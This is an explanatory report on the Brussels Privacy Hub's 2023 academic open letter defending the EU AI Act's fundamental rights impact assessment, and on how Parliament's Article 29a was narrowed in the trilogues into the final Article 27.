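# The Brussels Privacy Hub's 2023 letter on fundamental rights impact assessments in the EU AI Act

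## The rule at stake in the 2023 negotiations

In September 2023, the Brussels Privacy Hub launched an open letter, signed by more than 150 academics, defending one provision of the European Union's draft AI Act. The provision would require organisations to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using certain AI systems. A FRIA describes how the planned use could affect people's rights and how the organisation would limit the harm. "Fundamental rights" are, at a minimum, those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and the right to a fair trial. The European Parliament had added this requirement to its version of the Act in June 2023. The European Commission, which drafted the law, had left it out, and so had the Council, which represents the governments of the member states.

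### Risk classes, providers and deployers

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the first draft of the AI Act, sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It would have banned unacceptable uses, which included social scoring by public authorities. For limited-risk systems it mainly required transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and for minimal-risk systems it relied on voluntary codes of conduct. Most of the draft's requirements applied to high-risk systems.

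The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* sets out two ways a system could enter that class. It could be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check before sale, such as a medical device or a machine. Or its intended use could appear in Annex III, a list of uses that mainly threaten people's rights, including hiring, credit scoring, education, welfare, policing and migration. Parliament wanted a longer list. In *Protecting Fundamental Rights in the Age of AI*, Pop noted that Parliament's version added systems that very large online platforms use to recommend content, and systems meant to influence voters.

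The Act divides duties between two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, such as a bank, an employer or a city council, uses the system in its own activity. The Commission's draft called the deployer a "user", which is easy to misread as the person the system is used on. Parliament changed the term to "deployer" but kept the definition.

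### What the Commission's proposal left out

Under the 2021 proposal, providers of high-risk systems had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and to complete a conformity assessment before sale. For most Annex III uses, they would carry out that assessment themselves. Deployers had far fewer duties under Article 29, which required them to follow the provider's instructions, to use relevant input data where they controlled the input, to monitor the system and keep its logs, and to suspend it and alert the provider if they saw a risk. The proposal did not require deployers to assess beforehand how their own use of the system would affect the people concerned.

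The Commission had taken this division of labour from product safety law, where it makes sense because the manufacturer of a dishwasher, for example, knows best how to make it safe. In *Regulating AI in Europe*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Edwards (2022) objected that how an organisation uses and adapts an AI system can matter as much as how the provider built it. A developer of facial recognition might sell the same product to control entry to a prison and to track shoppers for advertising, and nobody can judge the risk of such a product without knowing how it will be used.

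Lawrence-Archer (2023) gives a clearer example in *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, a legal opinion that the campaign group Avaaz hosts online. The example is a system that quickly predicts how good a person is at solving problems. Very little is at stake when a game company uses it to set a new player's starting level. But if a public administration uses the same system to sort job applicants, a wrong or biased score can deprive someone of a career.

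The Commission's scheme took some account of use, because it classified systems by their intended purpose. The hiring tool would therefore count as high-risk and the game would not. But being on the high-risk list shows only that a use is of a risky kind. It does not determine which applicants the administration will test, what happens to those with low scores, or whether they can complain to anyone. *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022), by a coalition around the digital rights network EDRi, made the same point about face recognition in a particular shopping centre, which could satisfy every technical requirement in the Act and still amount to disproportionate surveillance.

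Deployers may also lack the means to assess a system themselves. Edwards described a chain in which an academic releases a training algorithm, a start-up builds a service on it, a cloud company packages the result, and a government department buys the package. Only the last step is a high-risk use. The department knows the context, but it may have no access to the model or the training data, no staff who could test them and no contractual right to demand changes. A deployer's assessment therefore depends on what providers hand over, and Edwards wanted the law to spread responsibility along the chain. Edwards also wanted a FRIA for every AI system under the Act, high-risk or not, but conceded in March 2022 that adding even a true advance assessment might look unrealistic at that stage.

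The fundamental rights impact assessment had precedents. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already required organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before handling personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. In a DPIA, the organisation must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to those people and set out safeguards. Human rights impact assessment grew out of the environmental and social assessment of large projects, and companies took it up more widely after the United Nations endorsed its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. The Dutch interior ministry had since developed a human rights assessment specifically for algorithms. EDRi quoted the Dutch digitalisation minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, who asked in Brussels in March 2022 whether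 it was enough for developers to assess certain risks and for deployers to assess mainly privacy.

### From campaign demand to Parliament's text

Civil society groups had been asking for a FRIA since 2021, the year the AI Act was proposed. Pingen (2022) reported in *Civil Society Organisations Call for Prioritisation of Fundamental Rights in AIA* that 115 of them issued a joint statement on 30 November 2021. The demands in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* include requiring every deployer of a high-risk system to conduct and publish a FRIA. EDRi and its partners then outlined what the assessment should contain.

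Members of the European Parliament took up the idea in 2022. On 30 June, the internal market and civil liberties committees debated some 3,000 amendments to the Act. Much of the discussion concerned rights in the use of high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. The Socialists and Democrats argued for an assessment before use, and several other political groups agreed. Brando Benifei, the Italian Socialist who led the internal market committee's work on the Act, called it "a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal". By January 2023, the two lead negotiators were discussing compromise wording that covered geographical scope, risks to particular groups, environmental impact and conformity with existing law, according to Agence Europe's *High risk AI systems, co-rapporteurs discuss inclusion of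 a fundamental rights impact*.

Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Amendment 413 inserted a new Article 29a, published in full in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024).

### Article 29a

Article 29a applied to public and private deployers of Annex III systems, except those in area 2, which covers critical infrastructure. It did not cover systems that were high-risk only because they were used in regulated products, although Lawrence-Archer's comparison table shows the duty applying to every high-risk system and the opinion uses a safety component in a personal watercraft as an example.

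Before putting a system into use, the deployer had to assess its impact "in the specific context of use". The assessment had nine compulsory elements:

- the purpose for which the deployer would use the system
- where, and for how long, it would use it
- the categories of people and groups that the use was likely to affect
- verification that the use complied with EU and national law on fundamental rights
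- the reasonably foreseeable impact on fundamental rights
- specific risks of harm to marginalised people or vulnerable groups
- the reasonably foreseeable harm to the environment
- a detailed plan for mitigating the harms and the negative impact on rights
- the governance arrangements, including human oversight, complaint handling and redress.

Much of Parliament's list follows EDRi's 2022 outline, including the geographic and temporal scope and the environmental item. Parliament dropped EDRi's separate checks on accessibility law and on the wider public interest, and added the governance arrangements. Under this list, the administration with the hiring tool would have to name the groups of applicants whom the scores might disadvantage, and decide before the first test who reviews a score and how a rejected candidate can contest it.

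A deployer that could not identify a detailed mitigation plan had to refrain from using the system and inform the provider and the national supervisory authority (Parliament's name for the national enforcer of the Act) without undue delay. Lawrence-Archer read this as a ban on deploying systems whose risks cannot be mitigated, but the wording is a little weaker. The duty to refrain depended on whether a plan existed, set no level of remaining risk above which use became unlawful, and initially left the deployer to judge its own plan. It still went further than the GDPR, under which an organisation that finds a high risk it cannot reduce must consult the data protection authority, which is then responsible for stopping the processing.

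A deployer had to complete the assessment before first use. In similar cases, it could draw on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing assessment. If it considered during use that the listed criteria were no longer met, it had to conduct a new FRIA.

Consultation was the most demanding part. While preparing the assessment, the deployer had to notify the supervisory authority and "relevant stakeholders" and, as far as possible, involve representatives of the people the system was likely to affect. The article named equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, data protection agencies and the social partners (trade unions and employers' organisations), and gave them six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized enterprises could skip this step, including notification, but had no other exemption, so a ten-person recruitment agency would still have to write the assessment and refrain from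 using the system if it had no mitigation plan. Public authorities could also be exempt from the consultation step in the exceptional situations covered by Article 47(1), the Act's emergency derogation.

Parliament gave the campaigners only part of the publication requirement they had asked for. Public authorities and "gatekeepers" (the very large platform companies that the EU's Digital Markets Act regulates) had to publish a summary of the results when they registered their use of the system in an EU database. The requirement did not cover ordinary banks or employers.

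Where the GDPR already required a DPIA, the deployer was to carry out the two assessments together and publish the DPIA "as an addendum". This wording is loose, because Parliament's revised Article 29 called for publishing only a summary of the DPIA, and most private deployers would have had no published FRIA to attach it to.

### The Council's position when talks opened

For an EU law of this kind, Parliament and the Council each adopt a position on the Commission's proposal. Their negotiators then meet in private, with the Commission present, to work out a common text, which both institutions must approve before it becomes law. These meetings are called trilogues. The AI Act negotiators had three versions to reconcile: the Commission's proposal of 2021, the Council's position of December 2022 and Parliament's amendments of June 2023. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets them side by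 side.

Ministers had agreed the Council's position on 6 December 2022 (Council of the EU, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022*, 2022). The text before them, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), added to the duties of deployers. They had to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep logs for at least six months. Public bodies, except for police, border, immigration and asylum authorities, had to register their use of high-risk systems. But the text did not require a FRIA. Its only reference to an impact assessment by deployers was the Commission's original provision that they should use the provider's information to carry out a DPIA where data protection law required one.

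The Council's position thus rested on the GDPR, and opponents of Article 29a were arguing that a second assessment would duplicate the DPIA. The two overlap, as Lawrence-Archer accepted, but the GDPR requires a DPIA only where an organisation processes personal data. One of the opinion's examples is a border agency that predicts where unseaworthy boats will appear, using only the routes of boats it has intercepted, and sends patrols there. People may drown if the prediction is wrong, but the GDPR would not have required the agency to carry out an assessment.

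The number of organisations that would have to carry out a FRIA also depended on a separate dispute over which Annex III systems counted as high-risk. The Council wanted to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament would have let providers argue that their system posed no significant risk, with an authority checking the claim. Pop saw a potential loophole in that threshold, and Article 29a would not have applied to deployers of a system that escaped the high-risk category through it.

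Spain took over the presidency of the Council on 1 July 2023 and began to test how far governments would compromise. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States* reported that one option was to move closer to Parliament's position on the FRIA but drop the six-week consultation. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter 33* reported that the presidency also asked whether to adopt the word "deployer" and whether the Act was the right place for matters such as sustainability, which had some bearing on the environmental item in Article 29a. In a paper of 10 July, the presidency asked governments whether they could be flexible. The headline of Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request* suggested that they might accept an assessment "subject to adjustments". The next trilogue was due on 18 July.

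## The letter and its arguments

The letter, dated 12 September 2023, reached the negotiators while they could still strengthen, weaken or drop the FRIA provision, Article 29a. At the trilogue of 18 July, they had settled some of the less controversial parts of the AI Act but left the FRIA open. On 25 September, the presidency of the Council of the EU listed the articles ready for confirmation at the next trilogue, on 2 and 3 October, and named three topics on which it hoped for a political deal: the classification of high-risk systems, the uses in Annex III and the scope of the Act. Article 29a was not on the agenda.

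### The initiators and signatories

Gianclaudio Malgieri, Alessandro Mantelero and Vincenzo Tiani launched the letter. Malgieri taught law at Leiden University and co-directed the Brussels Privacy Hub, Mantelero taught law at the Polytechnic University of Turin, and Tiani worked at the Hub. They addressed it to the representatives of the Council, the Commission and Parliament in the trilogue. *Norma UE su AI, "appello urgente per una solida valutazione d'impatto"* (Malgieri, Mantelero and Tiani, 2023), published the same day, contains the full text in Italian. The three feared that the talks would weaken Parliament's position, and in the launch announcement, which Tafani circulated in *Urgent appeal to approve a solid Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment*, the Hub warned that Parliament's proposal "risks being watered down".

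The letter had over 100 signatures at launch. By 27 September, five days before the October trilogue, the Italian news agency ANSA put the number at more than 150.

The Italian version lists about 100 signatories. Most are law professors at European universities, and many specialise in data protection or technology law, such as Mireille Hildebrandt in Brussels and Lee Bygrave in Oslo. Leiden and Utrecht have nine signatories each. The computer scientists include Bart Preneel of KU Leuven and Salvatore Ruggieri of Pisa, and the ethicists include Carissa Véliz of Oxford. Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, also signed, as did Niels van Dijk, who directs d.pia.Lab, a Brussels research group on data protection impact assessments, the GDPR's counterpart to fundamental rights impact assessments.

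Two American signatories, Marc Rotenberg and Merve Hickok, led the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Its European branch gave Malgieri and Mantelero an award for the letter in May 2024, according to Universiteit Leiden's *AI Policy Leaders Academia Award for Gianclaudio Malgieri* (2024).

### What they asked for

The main request, in the English wording that ANSA quoted, was "to adopt and strengthen" Parliament's provision on a mandatory FRIA "for both public and private institutions using AI technologies". The signatories wanted the assessment to rest on four things:

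- clear parameters for assessing how AI affects fundamental rights
- meaningful public summaries of the results
- participation by the people affected, especially those in a vulnerable position
- involvement of independent public authorities in the assessment, in audits, or in both.

In the third item, they called the people affected "end-users". They evidently meant people such as a job applicant scored by a hiring tool, although the term more naturally describes the recruiter who uses the tool.

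The phrase "institutions using AI technologies" is also broader than the provision the signatories were defending, which covered only high-risk systems. They did not ask for that limit to be removed. Later in the letter, they wrote about the effects of high-risk systems specifically, and the Hub stated in its announcement that Parliament's requirement was limited to them. Two days after the launch, Holistic AI misread the letter, reporting in its news tracker that over 110 academics wanted FRIAs for "all AI systems".

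The signatories proposed no amendments, so it is harder to tell what they meant by "strengthen". Their call for public summaries went further than Parliament's position, which required them only from public authorities and the largest platforms. Their wording on the role of public authorities was vague, and would cover anything from joint work on the assessment to an audit years later.

The request for clear parameters pointed to a gap in Article 29a. The article listed the topics that an assessment had to cover, but a deployer that found a possible effect on, say, non-discrimination would still have to decide how serious it was. It could consider how many people the system affects, how badly, and whether the harm is reversible. The signatories offered no such criteria. They promised a more detailed report on best practice within days, but no such report seems to have appeared. The initiators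 returned to the subject in separate articles. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out elements of a model template, and *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) discusses how to judge severity.

### Checking for harm before use

The signatories argued that AI systems can deeply harm people's rights, and that preventing this harm requires action before anyone uses the system. They said a systematic assessment would make organisations look for the harm in time. They based this on their own expertise and cited no cases.

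Avaaz did cite cases in its brief for the trilogue negotiators, *4 myths busted about Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIAs) for AI*. One was a Croatian tool that predicted how employable people were. Having a child aged two or under reportedly lowered the prediction for women, while the tool did not consider children's ages for men. An employment agency that had to write down which groups the tool might disadvantage would have had a fair chance of noticing this difference.

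In another case, Avaaz overstated what a FRIA would have achieved. The "Top 600" risk-profiling system in the Netherlands wrongly labelled people as potential criminals, and the police followed them, searched their homes and repeatedly arrested them. Avaaz wrote that a FRIA would have prevented this. It might have, but the police could also have written an assessment, decided that the intrusion was justified and continued.

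Industry groups mostly accepted that fundamental rights needed protection, but their main objection was duplication. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Siemens, wanted the negotiators to reject the FRIA. Its paper *AI Act trilogues* (2023) calls the proposal "well-intentioned" but "merely duplicative", since providers would already assess the risks and the GDPR already required DPIAs. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, saw "a double regulation". Its paper *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) points to the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15 and to the deployer's duty to monitor the system in use.

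Avaaz had commissioned Lawrence-Archer's legal opinion to test this objection, so the opinion is a form of advocacy, though a careful one. It covers three existing safeguards: the DPIA, the provider's risk management under Article 9, and incident reporting to authorities under Articles 61 to 63. Incident reporting is the weakest substitute for a FRIA, because it starts only after someone has been harmed, and people whose rights have been breached often struggle to get redress.

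The DPIA is a much better candidate. It is structured like a FRIA, and the GDPR refers generally to risks to people's "rights and freedoms". European data protection authorities had stated in 2017 that these could include free speech and non-discrimination. Lawrence-Archer first replied that some harmful uses involve no personal data, and the opinion gives other examples besides the border agency that tracks only boats. A railway could use anonymised demand data to set fares and raise prices for people who live far from work and cannot work from home. A navigation app could send drivers through quiet streets and worsen the air for residents whose data it never handles.

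These examples show that the GDPR has gaps, but neither train fares nor route advice for drivers was an obvious fit for Annex III, so Article 29a might not have covered them either. The boat example supports the argument better because Annex III included migration and border control.

Lawrence-Archer also noted that a system could be high-risk under the AI Act without triggering a DPIA. For example, software that schedules job interviews could count as high-risk because it is a recruitment system, but setting appointment times is unlikely to meet the GDPR's threshold for a DPIA. An opponent could reply that if scheduling interviews threatens nobody's rights, a compulsory FRIA for it is the kind of paperwork that industry was complaining about.

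The most persuasive reply is that, in practice, few DPIAs cover fundamental rights broadly. Guidance from the French and Irish data protection authorities and from the Dutch government concentrated on leaks, unauthorised access and similar risks, and the Irish examples did not mention discrimination by algorithms. An organisation that followed such guidance could complete a DPIA on a hiring tool without asking whether the tool ranked women lower. Lawrence-Archer conceded that the claim could not be proved conclusively, since organisations rarely publish their DPIAs, and relied partly on the client's instructions for it. Better guidance might have fixed part of the problem without a new law, but it would not have helped where the GDPR does not apply.

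### Dividing the work between providers and deployers

In response to the claim that providers already assess the risks, the signatories argued that each organisation's share of the burden should depend on the risk it brings into society and on its power to manage that risk. They said providers should assess the product in general, and deployers should also analyse its effects in their own setting.

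Industry groups accepted much of this. CCIA Europe's *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023), a position paper from a technology trade association, describes the deployer as best suited to identify whether a use is high-risk and to comply with the relevant rules. Bitkom likewise thought the final provider or deployer was best placed to judge the dangers. For generative AI, DIGITALEUROPE wanted deployers to carry certain transparency and safety duties because they understood the context better. It is awkward to hold this view and also argue that the provider's assessment is enough.

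The negotiations were further weakening that argument. The presidency's note of 25 September contained a provisionally agreed sentence limiting the provider's risk management under Article 9 to risks that the provider could reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. That would exclude, for example, the risk created when a city council decides to use a welfare system without a proper appeals procedure. Negotiators had also not settled whether Article 9 would cover fundamental rights, and the draft still had those words in square brackets, which marked points to be agreed later. Both Parliament's and the Council's versions of the article mentioned fundamental rights, although Lawrence-Archer had written that only Parliament's did.

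The opinion is somewhat at odds with the letter on how much providers should have to foresee. The signatories wanted providers to consider all potential uses of a product. Lawrence-Archer thought demanding this for general-purpose systems would be "completely unrealistic". One person might use a text generator to write a wedding speech, while a health service might use the same one to talk to people in a mental health crisis. The signatories' division of labour works better if the provider assesses the intended uses and explains the system's limits, and the deployer takes responsibility for the rest.

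Bitkom warned against shifting burdens onto deployers who lacked the data and know-how. It was writing about foundation models (large models that other companies build on), not fundamental rights impact assessments, but the objection applies equally to a small employer assessing a hiring tool it has bought.

A fundamental rights impact assessment does not require a deployer to examine the model's internal workings. Article 29a allowed the deployer to draw on the provider's assessment, and many of the questions concern matters the deployer controls, such as who reviews a decision. Avaaz added that a deployer that finds a problem can demand that the provider fix it, change how it uses the system, or commission an audit before starting to use it.

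This assumes that the deployer has some bargaining power. One of Avaaz's examples is SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, which holds data on around 70 million people and treats its scoring method as a trade secret. Avaaz suggested that a company unhappy with the secrecy would choose another product, but there may be no comparable one, because SCHUFA covers nearly every adult in the country. The letter also has no specific proposal for making providers hand over the information that a deployer needs.

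### Private companies and the cost to small firms

The signatories insisted that the duty should cover private as well as public deployers. They argued that companies using AI can have an enormous effect on people's rights, so exempting them would leave much of the harm unexamined. They added that common rules would create a level playing field, prevent undue concentrations of power and encourage responsible use in every sector.

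The first of these arguments is strong, because an applicant rejected by a biased tool loses the job whether the employer is a ministry or a supermarket. The argument about concentrations of power is weaker, and the signatories did not explain it. Identical duties might even help large companies, which have compliance departments and can spread the cost of an assessment over many customers, while small competitors cannot.

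Industry's other main objection was cost. DIGITALEUROPE expected "a substantial compliance burden without significantly improving safety" and doubted that a FRIA was relevant to many industrial and business-to-business systems. Avaaz replied that the deployer would only have to build on the provider's work, and that the assessment could save money by preventing lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation. It cited a group of investors with €1.55 trillion in assets who had told the Commission that human rights assessments would reduce liability. Neither side's paper estimated the cost of a single FRIA.

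In a September 2023 poll, Avaaz asked 800 people in Spain who worked in small and medium-sized enterprises whether the law should require all companies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before deploying high-risk AI. About 85% agreed, and 12.7% saw no benefit. Of those who agreed, 47.8% said they would want guidance from the Commission or a regulator. The poll shows that the idea was popular among employees in one country, but it is poor evidence about cost, since respondents would not necessarily have to do the assessments or pay for them.

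The Council presidency gave a better reply in its note of 25 September. The Council's 2022 position had exempted micro and small enterprises from the high-risk rules on credit scoring and on life and health insurance. The presidency proposed deleting both exemptions, partly because the impact on fundamental rights "would not depend on the size of the company". It was not discussing the FRIA, but the same reasoning applies, because a small lender can wrongly refuse a loan as easily as a large one. This is a reason to help small firms with guidance and templates before exempting them.

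Avaaz also suggested that, to keep costs down, a FRIA could apply only to the "highest risk" uses, such as medicine, policing, security and borders. That would have been a large concession. The examples omit hiring and credit scoring, which are typical private uses, although the same brief describes the harm they can do.

### Participation and box-ticking

The signatories wanted the assessment to be transparent, participatory and multidisciplinary. They argued that involving civil society groups, experts, universities and marginalised communities would improve it and make the rules on AI more legitimate. Participants may know things that an organisation doesn't. For example, a disabled applicant may see at once that a timed video interview puts some people at a disadvantage, when the personnel department has never thought about it. The argument about legitimacy is that people have more reason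 to accept a system if someone listened to them before it was introduced.

Bitkom predicted that the assessments would create pointless bureaucracy because deployers would simply "confirm the results of AI providers". The history of the DPIA gives some support to this worry about box-ticking. Lawrence-Archer noted that there had rarely been enforcement or litigation over the content of DPIAs, as opposed to whether an organisation had done one at all. Organisations have little reason to write a thorough assessment if nobody reads it.

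Three of the letter's four requirements can be read as a response to the risk that deployers will copy the provider's paperwork, though the signatories did not present them that way. A deployer that does so runs a greater risk of embarrassment if affected groups comment on the draft, the public can read a summary and an authority may audit the result. Lawrence-Archer relied on the contrast between such requirements and the GDPR, which requires consulting the people affected only "where appropriate" and does not require publication.

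How much this would have helped depends on details that the signatories did not discuss. Article 29a required deployers to involve representatives only "to best extent possible", which is not much firmer than the GDPR's wording. Consultation also requires work from the people consulted. A local disability group could not answer requests from every employer in its region within six weeks, and the letter does not address who would pay for its time. Bitkom worried that Parliament's separate requirement to consult workers' representatives might make companies hesitate to introduce AI.

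### One framework for several assessments

The signatories did not deny that organisations might face several overlapping assessments, but they wanted the FRIA coordinated with the others in the AI Act and elsewhere in EU law, including the DPIA and the risk assessments that the Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. Independent national authorities could apply one clear framework, so that companies would know their obligations and the consequences of not meeting them. The signatories argued that this would reduce the time and cost of compliance.

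Combining the assessments would reduce costs only in comparison with carrying out several uncoordinated ones. A company that had never had to write a FRIA would still face a new expense. Wolters Kluwer's *A deeper look into the EU AI Act trilogues* asked whether the FRIA was one of the heaviest duties on deployers. Combining two documents also does not settle who supervises them. A bank might have to satisfy a data protection authority and an AI supervisor that took different views of the same credit-scoring system. Bitkom raised a similar concern about the overlap between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, fearing confusion if different bodies enforced the rules.

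The two sides were nevertheless closest on coordinating the FRIA with the DPIA. The signatories praised Parliament's text for dealing consistently with organisations that needed both, and Lawrence-Archer thought organisations could easily resolve the overlap by doing the two together. In October 2023, DIGITALEUROPE still wanted the negotiators to reject the FRIA, but asked that, if they kept it, the law at least explicitly allow companies to combine their assessments.

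## What Article 27 kept of the letter's requests

A month after the academics launched their letter, the Council presidency sought a version of the FRIA that governments could accept. Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) reported that on 13 October 2023 the presidency sent governments discussion papers on fundamental rights, sustainability and workplace decisions to find out how much room it had to negotiate.

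### How the negotiators narrowed the FRIA

By mid-November, the Council had proposed three options, according to Wolters Kluwer. One kept Parliament's article but limited the assessment to matters the rest of the Act did not cover. Another had deployers send information to the enforcement authority on a template, such as an online form. The third dropped the separate article and merged the FRIA into the other requirements for high-risk systems.

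All the options applied only to public authorities. The Council justified this limit by saying that private companies would soon have similar duties under the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, a planned law on human rights and environmental harm in companies' operations and supply chains. The Council and other critics also argued that the extra burden could discourage companies from using AI in Europe.

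The due diligence argument had limited reach because the directive targeted large companies. A ten-person recruitment agency would have escaped both laws. In November, Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, and its counterpart for human rights institutions objected in *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards* that the directive also demanded less of the private sector than a FRIA would. Equality bodies enforce discrimination law against the organisations that use AI, so they need evidence of its effects, which is hard to get. They asked the negotiators to keep private companies in scope, to keep Parliament's detailed list of contents, and to make deployers collect input from equality bodies and similar organisations.

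Trade unions had a similar worry. In *AI Act being blunted?*, Eurocadres, a European trade union body for professionals and managers, complained that the presidency's compromise would shift the FRIA away from workplaces and leave it to developers.

More than sixty civil society organisations also signed an open letter on 28 September, as Agence Europe's *'AI Act', some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments* reported. Three groups wrote this letter, Amnesty International's *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*: the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), the European Civic Forum and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). It called for a FRIA for every high-risk system, including those that the police use. The groups also went further than the academics by asking for the findings themselves, not only summaries, to be public and open to feedback.

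On 23 October, the day before the next trilogue, twelve organisations wrote to Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, Parliament's two lead negotiators. Their letter, *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (Amnesty International, 2023), was mainly about police and migration uses of AI, but it also urged them to resist attempts to weaken the FRIA.

The presidency set out its final approach in a note to governments on 24 November, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). It considered "some form" of FRIA "absolutely necessary" for an overall deal with Parliament, and proposed one that would be "relatively light and easy to comply with". Only public bodies and private providers of "services of general interest" would have to carry it out. They would assess only what other legal duties, such as the DPIA, did not cover, and would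 concentrate on risks that the AI system's provider had not already reduced. A notification to the authority would replace the six-week consultation.

The draft attached to the note left out two parts of Parliament's text, the duty not to use a system without a mitigation plan and the item on environmental harm. A parallel draft in the same document still contained, in square brackets, Parliament's check that the use complied with fundamental rights law, but the presidency's own version also left that out.

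The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks, according to Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions*. JD Supra's *EU AI Act agreed* reported that the FRIA would apply to public bodies and "some financial services companies". The presidency's November draft had not named any financial companies, so Parliament seems to have regained some coverage of the private sector in the final two weeks of negotiations. European Sources Online records that Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, the Council approved it in May, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July. The published Act renumbered Article 29a as Article 27.

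### Who must assess

Under the 2024 wording on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, public bodies and private entities that provide public services must carry out a FRIA before using any Annex III system except those for critical infrastructure. Other private companies must do so only for two uses, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6* describes as checking people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance.

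The signatories wanted the duty to cover both public and private institutions, and the Act departs furthest from their letter on this point. The clearest gap is in hiring, because most employers are private.

The Act also leaves "private entities providing public services" undefined, as Technology's Legal Edge noted in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments under the EU AI Act* (2024). The preamble gives only examples, which the European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists as education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. A private hospital treating patients for the public health service is presumably covered. It is much less clear whether a fee-paying business school or a commercial landlord is. The presidency's November draft had a usable test, which was whether public authorities classed the service as of general interest and attached specific public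 service obligations to it. The adopted text has no such test, so a borderline company has to decide for itself whether it is covered.

The Act also keeps a loophole like the one Pop had seen in Parliament's text. Day, Iwańska and colleagues (2024), in *Packed with Loopholes*, noted that when a provider concludes that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, the deployer's duties no longer apply either. The provider must register its conclusion, so an authority can at least find and challenge it.

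### What the assessment must contain

Article 27 cut Parliament's nine elements to six:

- the deployer's processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information
- how the deployer will put human oversight into practice
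- what it will do if those risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

The deployer no longer has to verify that its use is lawful, and it can start using the system without a plan for reducing the harm. Suppose a welfare office expects its fraud-detection tool to wrongly flag single mothers more often than other claimants. The office could record that risk, describe its complaints desk, submit the form and start using the tool. Article 27 would not prevent this, though equality law or the GDPR might.

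This was the first of three criticisms in *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis by Amnesty International and a coalition of other groups. They objected that deployers must list risks but don't have to judge whether those risks are acceptable or to prevent them where possible, and that the required measures apply only once a risk has materialised, probably after someone has been harmed. This is fair to the last element on the list but slightly too harsh on the list as a whole, because human oversight, which is also on the list, can prevent harm, for example when a caseworker overrules a wrong score before the office stops a payment.

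Article 27 largely did not meet the letter's request for clear parameters. It lists topics, as Article 29a did, but gives no scale for judging how serious an effect is. It does not mention vulnerable groups, although Parliament had given them a separate item. The deployer must consider the risks to every category of people it identifies, which is broader in principle. But an office that identifies a single category, "benefit claimants", could easily miss a problem that affects only disabled claimants.

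In December 2023, ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* warned that fundamental rights impact assessments would not be meaningful unless the law set criteria or required the Commission to write guidelines in consultation with civil society. Article 27 instead requires the AI Office, the Commission body that helps enforce the Act, to write a questionnaire template to simplify compliance, but does not require it to consult anyone.

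Article 27's rules on reusing and repeating assessments are close to those in Parliament's version. If the deployer considers that something has changed, it must update the information, whereas Parliament's version could have required a new FRIA. Updating seems proportionate when a council merely starts using a system weekly instead of monthly. The weakness in both versions is that the deployer decides whether anything has changed.

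### What the public and the authorities learn

Article 27 does not require anyone to publish a FRIA, but registration makes some summaries public. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 49* page, public authorities and persons acting on their behalf must register their use of an Annex III system in an EU database. Each entry includes a summary of the findings of the FRIA and of any DPIA, according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page. This meets the letter's request for public summaries, but only for the public sector. Parliament would also have required summaries from the largest platform companies, but the final Act does not.

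For policing, migration, asylum and border control, the entry goes into a non-public section of the database. It contains only the deployer's contact details, those of the person submitting the entry and a link to the provider's entry, without the FRIA summary. Amnesty and its partners called this "very concerning" because they saw the risks to human rights as most severe in these areas. The presidency had argued in its November note that the police must be able to keep using AI in their "vital work". That may justify keeping operational details secret, but it is a weaker reason for hiding that a police force uses a particular kind of system.

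The Act kept participation only in its preamble. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 96* says deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, so a deployer can consult nobody and still comply. This falls well short of both the letter's request and Parliament's six-week consultation. Amnesty and its partners made this their second criticism and the secrecy around policing and migration their third.

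Article 27 only partly kept the letter's request to involve public authorities. After finishing the assessment, the deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. The authority does not have to approve them, and the deployer does not have to wait for a reply. Deployers may be exempt from notifying the authority under the Act's emergency procedure, for example for exceptional reasons of public security.

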